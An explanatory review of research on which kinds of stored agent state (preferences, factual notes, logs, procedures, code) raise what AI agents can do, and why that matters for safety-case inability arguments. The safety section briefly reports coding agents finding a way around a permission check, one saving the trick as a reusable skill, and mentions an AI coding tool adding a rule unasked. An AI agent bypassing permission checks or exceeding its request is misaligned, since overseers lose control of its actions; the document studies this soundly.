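# Which kinds of stored agent state raise what an AI agent can do

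## What does an AI agent keep between sessions, and when does a stored item carry capability?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Software called the harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The harness also supplies the tools and determines what text reaches the model at each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for programming.

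During training, a developer sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Ordinary use doesn't change them. When a session ends, its text drops out of the model's input, so the next session begins with the same weights and none of the earlier text. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that keeps nothing between sessions. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again, rereads the same introductory file and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

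To carry information between sessions, developers let the agent write files, which the harness loads into later sessions. Anything one session writes and a later session can read is persisted state, such as a line of notes, a database record or a program. Some persisted state only makes the agent more pleasant to work with, while some lets it finish jobs it otherwise couldn't. Anyone who wants to limit what an agent can do, but still let it remember its user, needs to tell the two apart.

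### How an agent learns while its weights stay fixed

Du writes the process as two equations, given here in slightly simplified notation:

action = π(x, R(M, x), g)

new M = U(M, x, action, o, r)

M is the store of files. At each step the agent receives an input x and has a goal g. The reading function R selects the parts of M relevant to x, and the model π turns the input, the retrieved text and the goal into an action. The writing function U then revises M based on the agent's action, the environment's response o and any sign of success or failure r. Writing changes only M, not π as training would, but it still changes the agent's later behavior because the action depends on both.

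Each function can fail on its own. U appends, summarizes, merges duplicates and deletes, and its errors persist. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two personal agents' stores after the agents had processed a history of conversations. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user. R can fail by leaving a useful file unopened. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, make the related point that a stored object can have no current influence but gain it later, when some operation brings it back into use.

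In an MIT experiment reported in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), thirteen copies of a coding agent each spent thirty hours on a simulated island with blocks, a rock and a ring, and no set task. Every hour the harness wiped the session's context and restored the island to its starting condition, so only the agent's files survived. Each agent then had one hour to complete a set goal, as did thirteen agents that were identical except for blank memory files. When the goal was to get as many objects as possible onto the island's highest point, the experienced agents averaged 10.3 and the blank ones 3.5. The weights were the same, so the files must account for the gap. When the goal was to build the tallest possible tower, the two groups scored about the same, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn that skill from scratch.

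### Five kinds of stored item

Suppose an assistant has worked for some months on a laboratory's server. Its store holds a note that the lab's director likes short answers, and another that the lab's software builds only with a particular flag on the build command. Its store also holds the full log of a three-hour repair the assistant carried out after the backup system failed. From that repair, the assistant also wrote a seven-step checklist and, later, a script that performs the repair.

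These are examples of five kinds of item: user preferences, factual notes, logs, learned procedures and reusable code. Researchers use several vocabularies for them, including one from the psychology of human memory. In that vocabulary, episodic memory holds particular events, semantic memory holds facts, and procedural memory holds skills. *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes semantic memory as "knowing that" and procedural memory as "knowing how", and treats logs mainly as the evidence from which an agent extracts both.

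*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides long-term memory by function. Factual memory covers what the agent knows about a user or the environment. Experiential memory covers how the agent improves, and the paper grades it by abstraction. Cases are nearly raw records of past work, strategies put the lessons of that work into words, and skills turn those lessons into something executable.

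| Kind | What it holds | Item on the laboratory's server | Term from psychology | Term in Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User preference | What a user likes, wants or is like | The director likes short answers | Semantic | Factual (user) |
| Factual note | A statement about the world or the working environment | The build needs a certain flag | Semantic | Factual (environment) |
| Log | A step-by-step record of a past session | The record of the three-hour repair | Episodic | Experiential (case), or factual if it serves as a record of events |
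| Learned procedure | Text on how to do a class of tasks | The seven-step repair checklist | Procedural | Experiential (strategy) |
| Reusable code | A program the agent can run again | The repair script | Procedural | Experiential (skill) |

The psychological terms put the director's taste and the build flag in the same category, although only the flag obviously affects whether a build succeeds. Du's example of a semantic record is a preference. After a user corrects the date format three times, the agent concludes that this user wants the day before the month. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead classifies memory by whom it serves. User-centric memory supports personalization, while agent-centric memory consolidates the agent's own experience and skills. This distinction is more promising for someone who wants to keep personalization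 and limit capability, but it still sorts items by their purpose rather than their measured effect.

These categories also overlap in real stores. A "skill" now means a folder that an agent loads when a task calls for it, with written instructions and often scripts, so one skill can hold both a learned procedure and reusable code. Hermes, one of the two agents in the audit described above, keeps user records, general memories and skill files in one long-term store. Even a single sentence, such as "The build needs this flag", can serve as either a fact or an instruction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies an item by how the agent uses it when it is retrieved, as semantic if it serves as a fact and procedural if it serves as an instruction.

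### A test for capability

Because these labels are so loose, an experiment is a better way to define capability. A stored item carries capability for a task if the agent succeeds less often without it, with the model, harness, task, and time and compute budget held fixed. Whether an item qualifies depends on all four. For example, a checklist may help a weak model but not a strong one that already has the steps in its weights, and an item that the harness never loads will have no effect, whatever it contains.

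To run the test on the laboratory's server, the experimenter would copy the machine with the backup fault in place and let the assistant attempt the repair, say, twenty times with its full store and then twenty times with the checklist deleted. Between attempts, the experimenter would restore both the machine and the store so that no run can use notes from an earlier one. The test needs repeated attempts because the same agent can succeed on one and fail on the next.

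*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends the same comparison for a whole store, subtracting an agent's performance after a reset from its performance with its accumulated state. It also lists three interventions: switching off writing, so the agent records nothing new; switching off reading, so the files stay in place but the model can't see them; and clearing the store. If performance drops equally under all three, the files matter and the agent was using them. If a full store does no better than an empty one, the problem may be what the agent wrote or what it failed to read.

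Researchers can also remove much smaller pieces of stored state. When Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of a single technique from an agent's files, the average number of towers it built fell from six to two. *StateWise* (2026) tests corrupted records as well as correct and absent ones. It changes one record at a time across 150 cases and keeps the other records, the task and the starting workspace the same. Corrupted records reduced task completion and led to unsafe actions. A stored item can therefore make an agent less capable, in which case deleting it helps.

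The simplest measure of the effect is uplift, in percentage points:

uplift = success rate with the item − success rate without it

Uplift has a ceiling that depends on the starting point. An agent that already succeeds 95% of the time cannot gain more than five points. Normalized gain corrects for this by dividing uplift by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (rate with − rate without) / (1 − rate without)

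The formula comes from a 1998 study of physics teaching by Richard Hake. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to agents that worked on the same 87 tasks with and without skills written for those tasks. One agent, the model GPT-5.5 in a harness called OpenHands, passed 51.5% of the tasks without skills and 67.3% with them, an uplift of 15.8 points. It had failed 48.5% of the tasks without skills, so the skills closed 32.6% of the gap to a perfect score (15.8 / 48.5). The two measures can rank agents differently. The weaker model MiniMax M2.7 gained more points, 16.8, but closed only 20.5% of its much larger gap.

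Both numbers depend on what counts as success. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) scored the same kind of comparison in two ways. With partial credit, skills helped every model by a similar amount (5.1 to 7.4 points). Under a strict score, which required the agent to satisfy every requirement, the gain rose steeply with the model's ability before it had any skills (the correlation was at least 0.95). For tasks where only complete success matters, the partial-credit figures therefore understate how much the benefit of skills depends on the model's ability.

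### Four effects that look alike

An uplift figure can reflect quite different changes, and the most serious for safety is when an agent becomes able to do a task it couldn't do before. In the SkillsBench trials, one task in intrusion detection (spotting break-ins on a computer network) went from no successes without skills to 81.5% with them. But Li and colleagues ran only three trials on each of 18 combinations of model and harness, and 54 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of about 5%, so the trials can't show that the task was impossible without skills.

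More often, an item makes success more reliable. The assistant might complete the backup repair on four attempts out of ten without its checklist and on eight out of ten with it. The checklist hasn't made a new task possible, since a patient user could have retried until the repair worked. But improving reliability on short tasks can make a longer task feasible, because the agent has to succeed at every stage. If a job has five stages and the agent gets through each with a probability of 80%, it completes the whole job about a third of the time. At 95% per stage, it does so about three times in four.

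A stored item can also reduce the time or computing a task takes without changing the final result. When Cloos and colleagues erased one throwing technique from an agent's files, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the island's highest point. With a ten-minute limit, the same erasure would have looked like the loss of an ability, so the removal test has to state its budget as well as hold it fixed. Cost also matters in itself, because someone who pays for computing can make many more attempts when each one is cheap.

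Finally, an item may make the agent's answers suit the user better. If the experimenter deletes the note about short answers, the assistant should repair the backup system as often as before, but the director will like its reports less. The note therefore has no uplift when measured by repairs, though it may have more than any other stored item when measured by the director's ratings. Studies of personalization often use scores like these ratings, and a high score of this kind is not evidence that stored preferences raise what an agent can do.

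### What can spoil the test

The most obvious danger is that the store contains the answer to the test. If the experimenter reproduces exactly the fault that the assistant once spent three hours on, the assistant can copy the fix from its old log. Storage does help in that case, but the result is little evidence of how the assistant would handle the next fault. Li and colleagues guarded against this by requiring each skill to cover a class of problems and by having contributors write skills independently of the benchmark. They also rejected submissions whose skills contained file names, special numbers, commands or outputs specific to the test. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends going further by distinguishing between repeating a past episode, solving an unseen variant, and carrying a shared structure over to a different task.

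Overlap between items is harder to deal with, because it can hide their capability. Suppose that the laboratory's assistant completes 90% of repairs with its full store. Deleting either the script or the checklist leaves that rate unchanged, because the assistant uses the other, but deleting both lowers it to 20%. Tested one at a time, each item has an uplift of zero, even though together they add 70 percentage points. It is just as easy to overcount. If the script works only when the assistant also has the note about the build flag, deleting either one removes the whole benefit, and an experimenter who adds up the two results will count it twice. Measuring five items properly requires testing all 32 combinations, which few experiments attempt.

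Overlap also arises unplanned, because agents summarize their logs and then write procedures from those summaries. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that deleting a source record may not remove its influence on what the agent has derived from it. This is why Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of a technique, not just the main entry.

An agent with a store reads more text than one without, and may also take more steps or reason for longer. Some of its advantage could come from this extra computing rather than from the content of the files. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results, because adding a skill lengthens the model's input, and they call for comparisons with random or irrelevant text of the same length. Other useful controls give the agent its whole unprocessed history, a fixed reference library, or an equal allowance of computing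 with no memory. Experiments without any of these controls can still show that a store helps, but not which property of the store is responsible.

### Why the question matters for safety

Before releasing a system, a developer may want to show that it cannot cause a particular harm. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this an inability argument, which claims that "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They judged that developers in 2024 largely relied on such arguments, openly or implicitly. In their template for cyberattacks, the developer first describes a way the harm could come about. For instance, the system might enable a non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in the field could. The developer then tests the system on proxy tasks, such as hacking exercises. If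 it does badly enough on them, the developer infers that it could not cause the harm.

The inference has to hold for as long as the system is in use. One premise in *Safety Cases* (2024) is that AI systems will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a broader version of the claim, that the system is incapable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Both claims are harder to support for an agent that writes files. A test that starts each run on a clean machine measures the agent with an empty store, but after six months in a laboratory, or in a criminal's hands, the store is no longer empty. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission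 check. One keeps nothing, so the trick has no effect on later work, while the other saves it as a skill, scores well with it and uses it again.

An inability argument has to show that the agent's success rate on the dangerous task would stay below the level the developer considers dangerous, even with the most helpful store the agent could come to hold. The rate measured with an empty store is only a starting point. Adding an average uplift to it does not give the maximum, because a store might add nothing on ninety-nine tasks and supply the one missing step on the hundredth. Most experiments on agent memory report averages because they are designed to test whether memory is worth having.

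Developers can make the tests more demanding. *Safety Cases* advises them to fine-tune the model (train it further) on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks, and to show a margin of safety by checking that the system also fails at easier versions. A model that fails after such training is less likely to succeed because of a checklist, and a wide margin leaves room for a good deal of uplift. Neither measure is a guarantee, because, as *Safety Cases* warns, the demonstrations may be too few or may miss the strategy by which the system would succeed. A store can also hold facts about a particular target that no demonstrator had. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, expresses doubt that behavioral tests alone could ever give enough assurance for a high-stakes release. An untested store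 makes that assurance even harder to reach, and how much harder depends on what each kind of item can add.

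## Do stored user preferences raise what an agent can do?

Memory software often saves a user's preference from a request about something else. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The software picks out the allergy and saves it as a line of text. When the user asks for a Thai dish in a later session, the software has to find that line among everything else it has stored.

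Many systems select stored preferences by their similarity to the request. They convert each stored line and each new request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and pick the few lines whose embeddings are closest to the request's. Other systems load a short user profile or the whole conversation history every time. In each case, the model receives the preference as extra text next to the request.

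Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, describe the effect of user information as a change in probabilities. Without this information, the model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each possible answer y to a request x. With user information u, the probability becomes p(y | x, u). Most requests have many acceptable answers. For instance, a correct repair report for the laboratory's director could be three lines or three pages long, and the note about short answers shifts probability from the long correct reports to the short ones. A stored preference adds no knowledge of how to do the task, so its uplift should be close to zero whenever success doesn't depend on who is asking.

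### Preferences on tasks with a right answer

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose et al., 2025) is the most direct test of this reasoning. The study took 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks in mathematics, logic, science and social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented users. The users' preferences were about the explanation, such as how much jargon or how many analogies to include. Twenty-one models answered each problem once with no user information and once with the user's full preference profile and an instruction to adapt to it. Average accuracy fell 3.4 points, from 65.2% without the profile to 61.8% with it.

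Personalization brought a 12.1% loss on AIME, a mathematics competition, but a 5.4% gain on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. Li, Bose and colleagues conjecture that training on mathematics rewards a narrow set of solution paths, and that a preference can lead the model away from them. For example, a user who wants to avoid calculus may rule out the method the model uses most reliably. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may lose less. The loss may also come from the instruction to adapt to the user's profile. An agent that only had the profile in its files might ignore it on a mathematics problem.

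Other experiments mix preferences with other personal details. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched a user profile and retrieved memories on and off separately in 13 models. The memories were related to the question but contained nothing that would answer it. Accuracy on standard reasoning and knowledge questions fell most when the model had the profile, but the profile covered age, health and mood as well as preferences.

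Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, each with a user who insisted on a wrong answer. This pressure lowered average accuracy by 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding a description of the user's background and personality to the prompt increased the drops by about one point, to 15 and 16. Kelley and Riedl didn't test the description without the user's wrong claim.

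Personal memories also don't seem to change an agent's abilities much when they are stored as learned vectors instead of text. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) compresses them this way. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 90.8% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 92.3% for the unmodified model, and 70.3% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.5%.

*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent at work. The researchers reconstructed 206 real sessions in which 13 developers had worked with coding agents. A model used about 80% of each developer's sessions to write a file of that developer's recurring preferences. The researchers then replayed the remaining sessions with another model playing the developer, and a third model scored the completed work out of 100.

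In the main comparison, the agent averaged 65.3 without a file and 67.6 with the developer's own preferences. It did just as well with the preferences of a different developer, chosen at random (67.8), and best with a generic file distilled from all 13 developers (68.4). Only the generic file's gain was statistically significant. The gain more likely came from general working habits than from knowledge of the particular developer, because another developer's file helped just as much and the method also collected guidance on checking work and handling corrections. Such guidance is partly procedure, even when it is worded as a preference.

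Huang, Du and Lan also tested the developers' own files in eight combinations of the model that wrote the file and the model that used it. Scores changed by between −1.9 and +3.3 points, and one gain was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a third of the time.

These results fit the view that preferences add little to problem-solving, but they don't establish it for agents. *PrefDisco* tested answers to questions, not long tasks with tools, and the programming study couldn't fully separate preferences from advice. We can only infer that preferences have a small effect on what an agent can do in long, hard tasks, based on how preferences work and the lack of a reliable gain on these tests.

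### When the preference is the missing information

Stored preferences raise what an agent can do when success means choosing what suits a particular person. No model can reliably recommend a safe dish to someone whose allergy it has no record of. In tests of a question-answering agent, *The Personalization Paradox* (2025) found that personalization helped most when the answer depended on who the user was or which rules applied to their situation. For generic fact lookup, personalization mostly changed the wording of the answers.

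*Know It, Act on It* shows how much stored preferences can help an agent, and how often agents fail to use them. Feng, Ma and Chersoni took 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users and embedded each in conversations where the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing during another task, or only implied it through behavior. They fed these conversations to 16 systems, ranging from models that reread the entire history to dedicated memory software. They then tested each preference twice, in separate sessions. In one, they asked about it directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). In the other, they set a task that it should affect, such as planning a spring picnic, without mentioning it.

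Without the conversations, the models answered fewer than 3% of the direct questions correctly. With them, Gemini 3.1 Flash answered 99.5% correctly when the user had stated the preference outright. By the removal test, stored preferences greatly raise what the models can do on this task. The gain is narrow, because the store contains the answer and the answer concerns one person.

Manipulating the user is an exception to that narrowness, because personal details may be exactly what the agent lacks for that task. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that more precise use of memory could serve profiling and manipulation. Evaluators assessing that risk can't assume preferences are harmless just because they don't help with mathematics.

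On the second test, the systems did much worse. A system passed if a judging model found that its answer took the preference into account better than an answer from the same model without memory. For preferences that users had stated outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% but passed the practical test on only 37.7%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash the figures were 99.5% and 71.9%. Feng, Ma and Chersoni summarize the gap as a utilization rate:

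utilization rate = preferences recalled and acted on / preferences recalled

The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, reached about two-thirds. GPT-4o-mini reached 16.3% with the full history and 54.6% with Mem0, memory software that extracts short facts from conversations. The rate was lowest for health preferences, where failing to act could do the most harm. Thirteen of the 16 systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents may well do better.

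To find out why agents failed to use what they could recall, the experimenters examined 722 such failures in the Mem0 system. Pasting the relevant conversation into the prompt fixed 30.7% of them, so in those cases the software hadn't retrieved the right passage. Replacing the conversation with a plain statement of the preference fixed another 53.0%, so in those cases the model had been unable to extract the preference from the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model failed to apply the preference even when it was stated plainly.

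Clear wording and reliable loading would therefore have fixed more than four-fifths of these failures. This doesn't show that an agent should load every preference in every session, because the experiment supplied only the one relevant preference, while a real profile also contains many irrelevant ones.

### Preferences that distort a request

An accurate stored preference can make an assistant's answer worse. Feng, Gan and colleagues describe a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them fall asleep. The memory software retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

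Their benchmark, RPEval, measures how well models avoid this mistake. For each request and preference, the model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small model Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although their prompt included an instruction to judge whether each preference applied. When a request came with several preferences, people classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, but no model did so more than 6% of the time.

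Feng, Gan and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Their results only partly support this, because the smallest model had the lowest score with a single preference. Newer models still have the problem. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which tests models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes an "over-personalization tax," in which models mention true facts about a user that a tactful answer would leave out.

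Part of the fault lies in retrieval. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems tend to return something even when no stored memory is relevant, and that models then give it too much attention. Better matching wouldn't be enough, because the rhythm preference really is similar in topic to the request for sleep music. Feng, Gan and colleagues instead have the model consider what the user could have meant, using Bayes' rule:

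P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

The user's history makes the last term larger for rhythmic music. But someone who wanted rhythmic music is unlikely to ask for help falling asleep, so the second-to-last term is small for that interpretation and the method chooses the calmer one. The method resolved about 80% of a set of known failures from a large commercial assistant.

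Personal information can also distort models' factual answers and reasoning. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, small models played students who questioned larger models, the teachers, about facts the students didn't know. The students' final answers were on average 10.5% less accurate when the teacher had access to the user's history. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *DRIFTLENS* that stored attributes such as age and occupation changed models' reasoning on open-ended questions, even when the final answers remained plausible.

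### What personalization is worth to users

Any limit on what agents may retain has to be weighed against what users would lose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a direct test of whether users prefer answers written with stored memories. Each of the 87 participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT account that produced a profile and a list of recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine retrieved memories and one with none. Participants saw the two answers side by side, without being told which was which, and chose the one they would rather receive.

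The experimenters also varied the instructions for using memory. The conservative version allowed it only where it would meaningfully improve the answer, the ordinary version allowed it where it was relevant and appropriate, and the aggressive version allowed it wherever possible. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

| Condition | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without memory | About the same |
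|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative instructions | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary instructions | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive instructions | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Memory gave at best a small advantage, which could easily be chance, and was a clear disadvantage when the model used it at every opportunity. The differences between models were larger. Under the same ordinary instructions, participants favored memory with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 but rejected it by almost two to one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the value of a stored preference depends heavily on how the model uses it.

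Two of the comparisons show how hard it is to predict what people will like. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the agent had to ask what "them" meant. With a stored note about a film trilogy, it suggested one film a night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The agent with memory proposed noon, when the participant was usually most productive, but the participant judged the generic schedule produced without memory much better.

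The study may understate how much memory helps. When collecting queries, the experimenters instructed ChatGPT to skip those that depended on earlier conversations, where memory should help most. They then selected the pairs whose answers differed most because of memory, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Individual judgments were also unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favored the same answer 68% of the time.

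Human judgments are a better guide than automatic scores. On the 291 comparisons where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, judging with access to the same memories, chose it 67.2% of the time. Studies that rely on such judges may therefore overstate how much users gain from personalization.

There is less evidence from everyday work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed experienced developers about their coding agents. When the developers explained what made a tool productive, 36 mentioned how well it carried out requests and only four mentioned customization, such as rules that state a user's preferences. The others may still want to keep their rules, since people answering an open question tend to name only what comes to mind first.

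A more practical benefit would be that users repeat themselves less. Huang, Du and Lan measured this by counting the replayed sessions in which the simulated developer had to follow up after the first request. With a file of the developer's own preferences, the share of these sessions fell in four of the eight model pairings and rose in the other four. However, the simulated developer followed up on unmet requirements, while a real one might also value an agent that does the same work in a more familiar style.

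## How much capability do factual notes carry?

A task can depend on a factual note no matter who the user is. If the laboratory's software builds only with a certain flag, an assistant that doesn't know the flag will fail for everyone. But the assistant might find the flag within a minute by reading an error message, and then the note hardly matters. In some experiments, one or two sentences account for most of an agent's success at a task, while in others whole files of facts make no measurable difference.

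### Thirty hours on an island

The MIT experiment on the simulated island gives the clearest evidence that notes can carry capability. Cloos and colleagues ran their thirteen agents on Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The agents perceived the island only as a text list of objects with their positions and sizes, and acted through six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Under a hidden rule, new blocks appeared if the rock landed hard enough.

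Each agent kept two memory files, one for knowledge and techniques and one for logging events. It had instructions to put lessons in the first file, not the log. At the start of each session, the harness loaded the knowledge file in full but only a one-line summary of each log entry. The agents also wrote scripts, but Cloos and colleagues describe the content of the two memory files as the only difference between the experienced agents and the blank ones.

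The notes mixed facts with procedures. One agent recorded the fact that walking into a block doesn't push it. The same file contained a learned procedure, a ten-step route to the top of the Spire with coordinates for each step. The comparison between the two groups therefore measures the combined effect of facts and procedures.

| Goal, with one hour to reach it | 13 agents with 30 hours of notes | 13 agents with blank files |
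|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly, without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar overall, but two agents got no higher than four blocks | Similar overall, and every agent got higher than four blocks |

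The first result depends on the hidden rule that a hard throw of the rock produces new blocks. Twelve blocks are enough for only two five-block towers, so a third tower requires new ones. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered the rule during their thirty hours. One blank agent also discovered it within its hour, but only after it had built two towers and declared that two was the maximum.

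Building the tallest tower does not require knowing a hidden fact, and experienced agents had no advantage at it. The two experienced agents that stopped at four blocks did worse than every blank agent, which suggested to Cloos and colleagues that some notes were harmful.

### Three erasures

To find out which notes mattered, Cloos and colleagues picked three of the experienced agents. For each one, they erased every mention of one piece of knowledge from the notes and the log. They then gave the edited agent and its unedited version five one-hour runs on each of the four goals.

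Agent 2 lost the block-making technique, and its average fell from six towers to two, the number that the starting blocks allow. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change, so the edit hadn't damaged its memory in general.

One true and useful note in Agent 1's files raised one of its scores and lowered another. The note described how to throw a block onto the Spire while jumping. A block thrown straight up from the ground at full speed falls short, but one thrown mid-jump also picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher. Erasing the note turned a 60-second job into a 19-minute one. It also increased the number of objects Agent 1 got onto the Spire in an hour, probably because the agent went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower per object but more reliable.

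The island's designers hadn't known that this throw was possible. An AI coding tool had added the rule without being asked while writing the simulator, and six of the thirteen agents discovered it. Anyone listing in advance the facts to keep out of the agents' files would have missed it.

The third erasure removed a false belief. Agent 7's notes included the claim that placing blocks doesn't stack them reliably, and advice to throw them into position instead. After the erasure, the agent built significantly taller towers. Agent 12 had a similar problem. Its notes listed as "verified" that a jump lifts the body about two centimeters, and included advice not to try climbing. It never got onto a platform in its thirty hours or in the tests, although the other agents climbed them regularly. Cloos and colleagues didn't erase that belief, so its effect is less certain.

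Agent 2's ability to build a third tower depended on the note "A hard throw of the rock makes new blocks." Most of the classification schemes would file this note as a fact about the world. It contains no steps, but a capable model that needs blocks and knows how to throw can work out the steps from it. A rule that deleted every procedure and kept every fact could therefore leave this capability in place.

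Each erasure covered both the notes and the log, so the experiment can't show how much the notes contributed alone, or whether the agent could have recovered the technique from its log. The three agents were also chosen deliberately, and the five runs per goal all test the same agent's history rather than five different histories. Chance is a smaller concern, because twelve comparisons (three agents times four goals) would produce 0.6 false positives on average at the usual 5% threshold, and Cloos and colleagues report four changes.

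### Notes about a code repository

More than 60,000 public software repositories include a context file of factual notes for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. A typical file describes how the code is organized, which tools to use, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. Developers write some of these files by hand and have an agent generate others.

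In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether context files help coding agents. They collected 138 bug-fixing and feature-adding tasks from 12 little-known repositories whose developers had written context files. They added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark that draws on popular repositories without such files. Four agents, each a combination of model and harness, attempted every task both without a context file and with one the agent had generated beforehand. On the 138 tasks, the agents also worked with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed all the task's tests.

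| Success rate on the 138 tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Compared with having no file, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On SWE-bench Lite, the generated files lowered success by half a point, which is also well within chance. The generated files clearly raised the cost of running the agents, by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks.

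The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it. They also ran more tests, and searched and read more of the code. This extra work explains the higher cost but seldom turned a failure into a success.

Descriptions of how the code is organized, which most of the context files contained, didn't help either. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first opened a file that the real fix had changed. This number didn't drop meaningfully for any agent, as it should have if the descriptions helped agents find the relevant code. It rose for GPT-5.1 mini, which spent steps looking for the context file and rereading it, although the harness had already put the text in its input.

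After generating the context files, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all the other documentation from the repositories and ran three of the four agents again. The generated files then raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that the generated files had added so little because they mostly repeat what an agent can read elsewhere in the repository, and so help only when that other documentation is gone. The gain is still small, probably because the agents could read the code itself.

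*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) followed up with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The experiment used 17 tasks from three repositories and 288 scored runs. The agent had either no notes, the full context file in its prompt, or a small wiki whose pages it could open as needed. Claude passed 53.3% of its runs with no notes and 55.6% with either the file or the wiki. Codex passed 58.8% with no notes, 56.9% with the file and 52.9% with the wiki.

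Khatri then examined four runs that nearly passed. In one, the agent built an entire optimization step, but with a bug. In another, the agent was supposed to renew a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure instead. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. The login case is debatable, since one sentence in a note could have specified the right design. The real context file contained no such sentence, and when Khatri reran this task and another near miss under all three conditions, adding notes didn't lead the agent to pass either one.

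Even where a note didn't change the result, it sometimes saved time. One repository's file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and its average time per attempt fell from about 45 minutes to 34. This comparison covers only five tasks and isn't statistically significant, and Codex showed no such saving.

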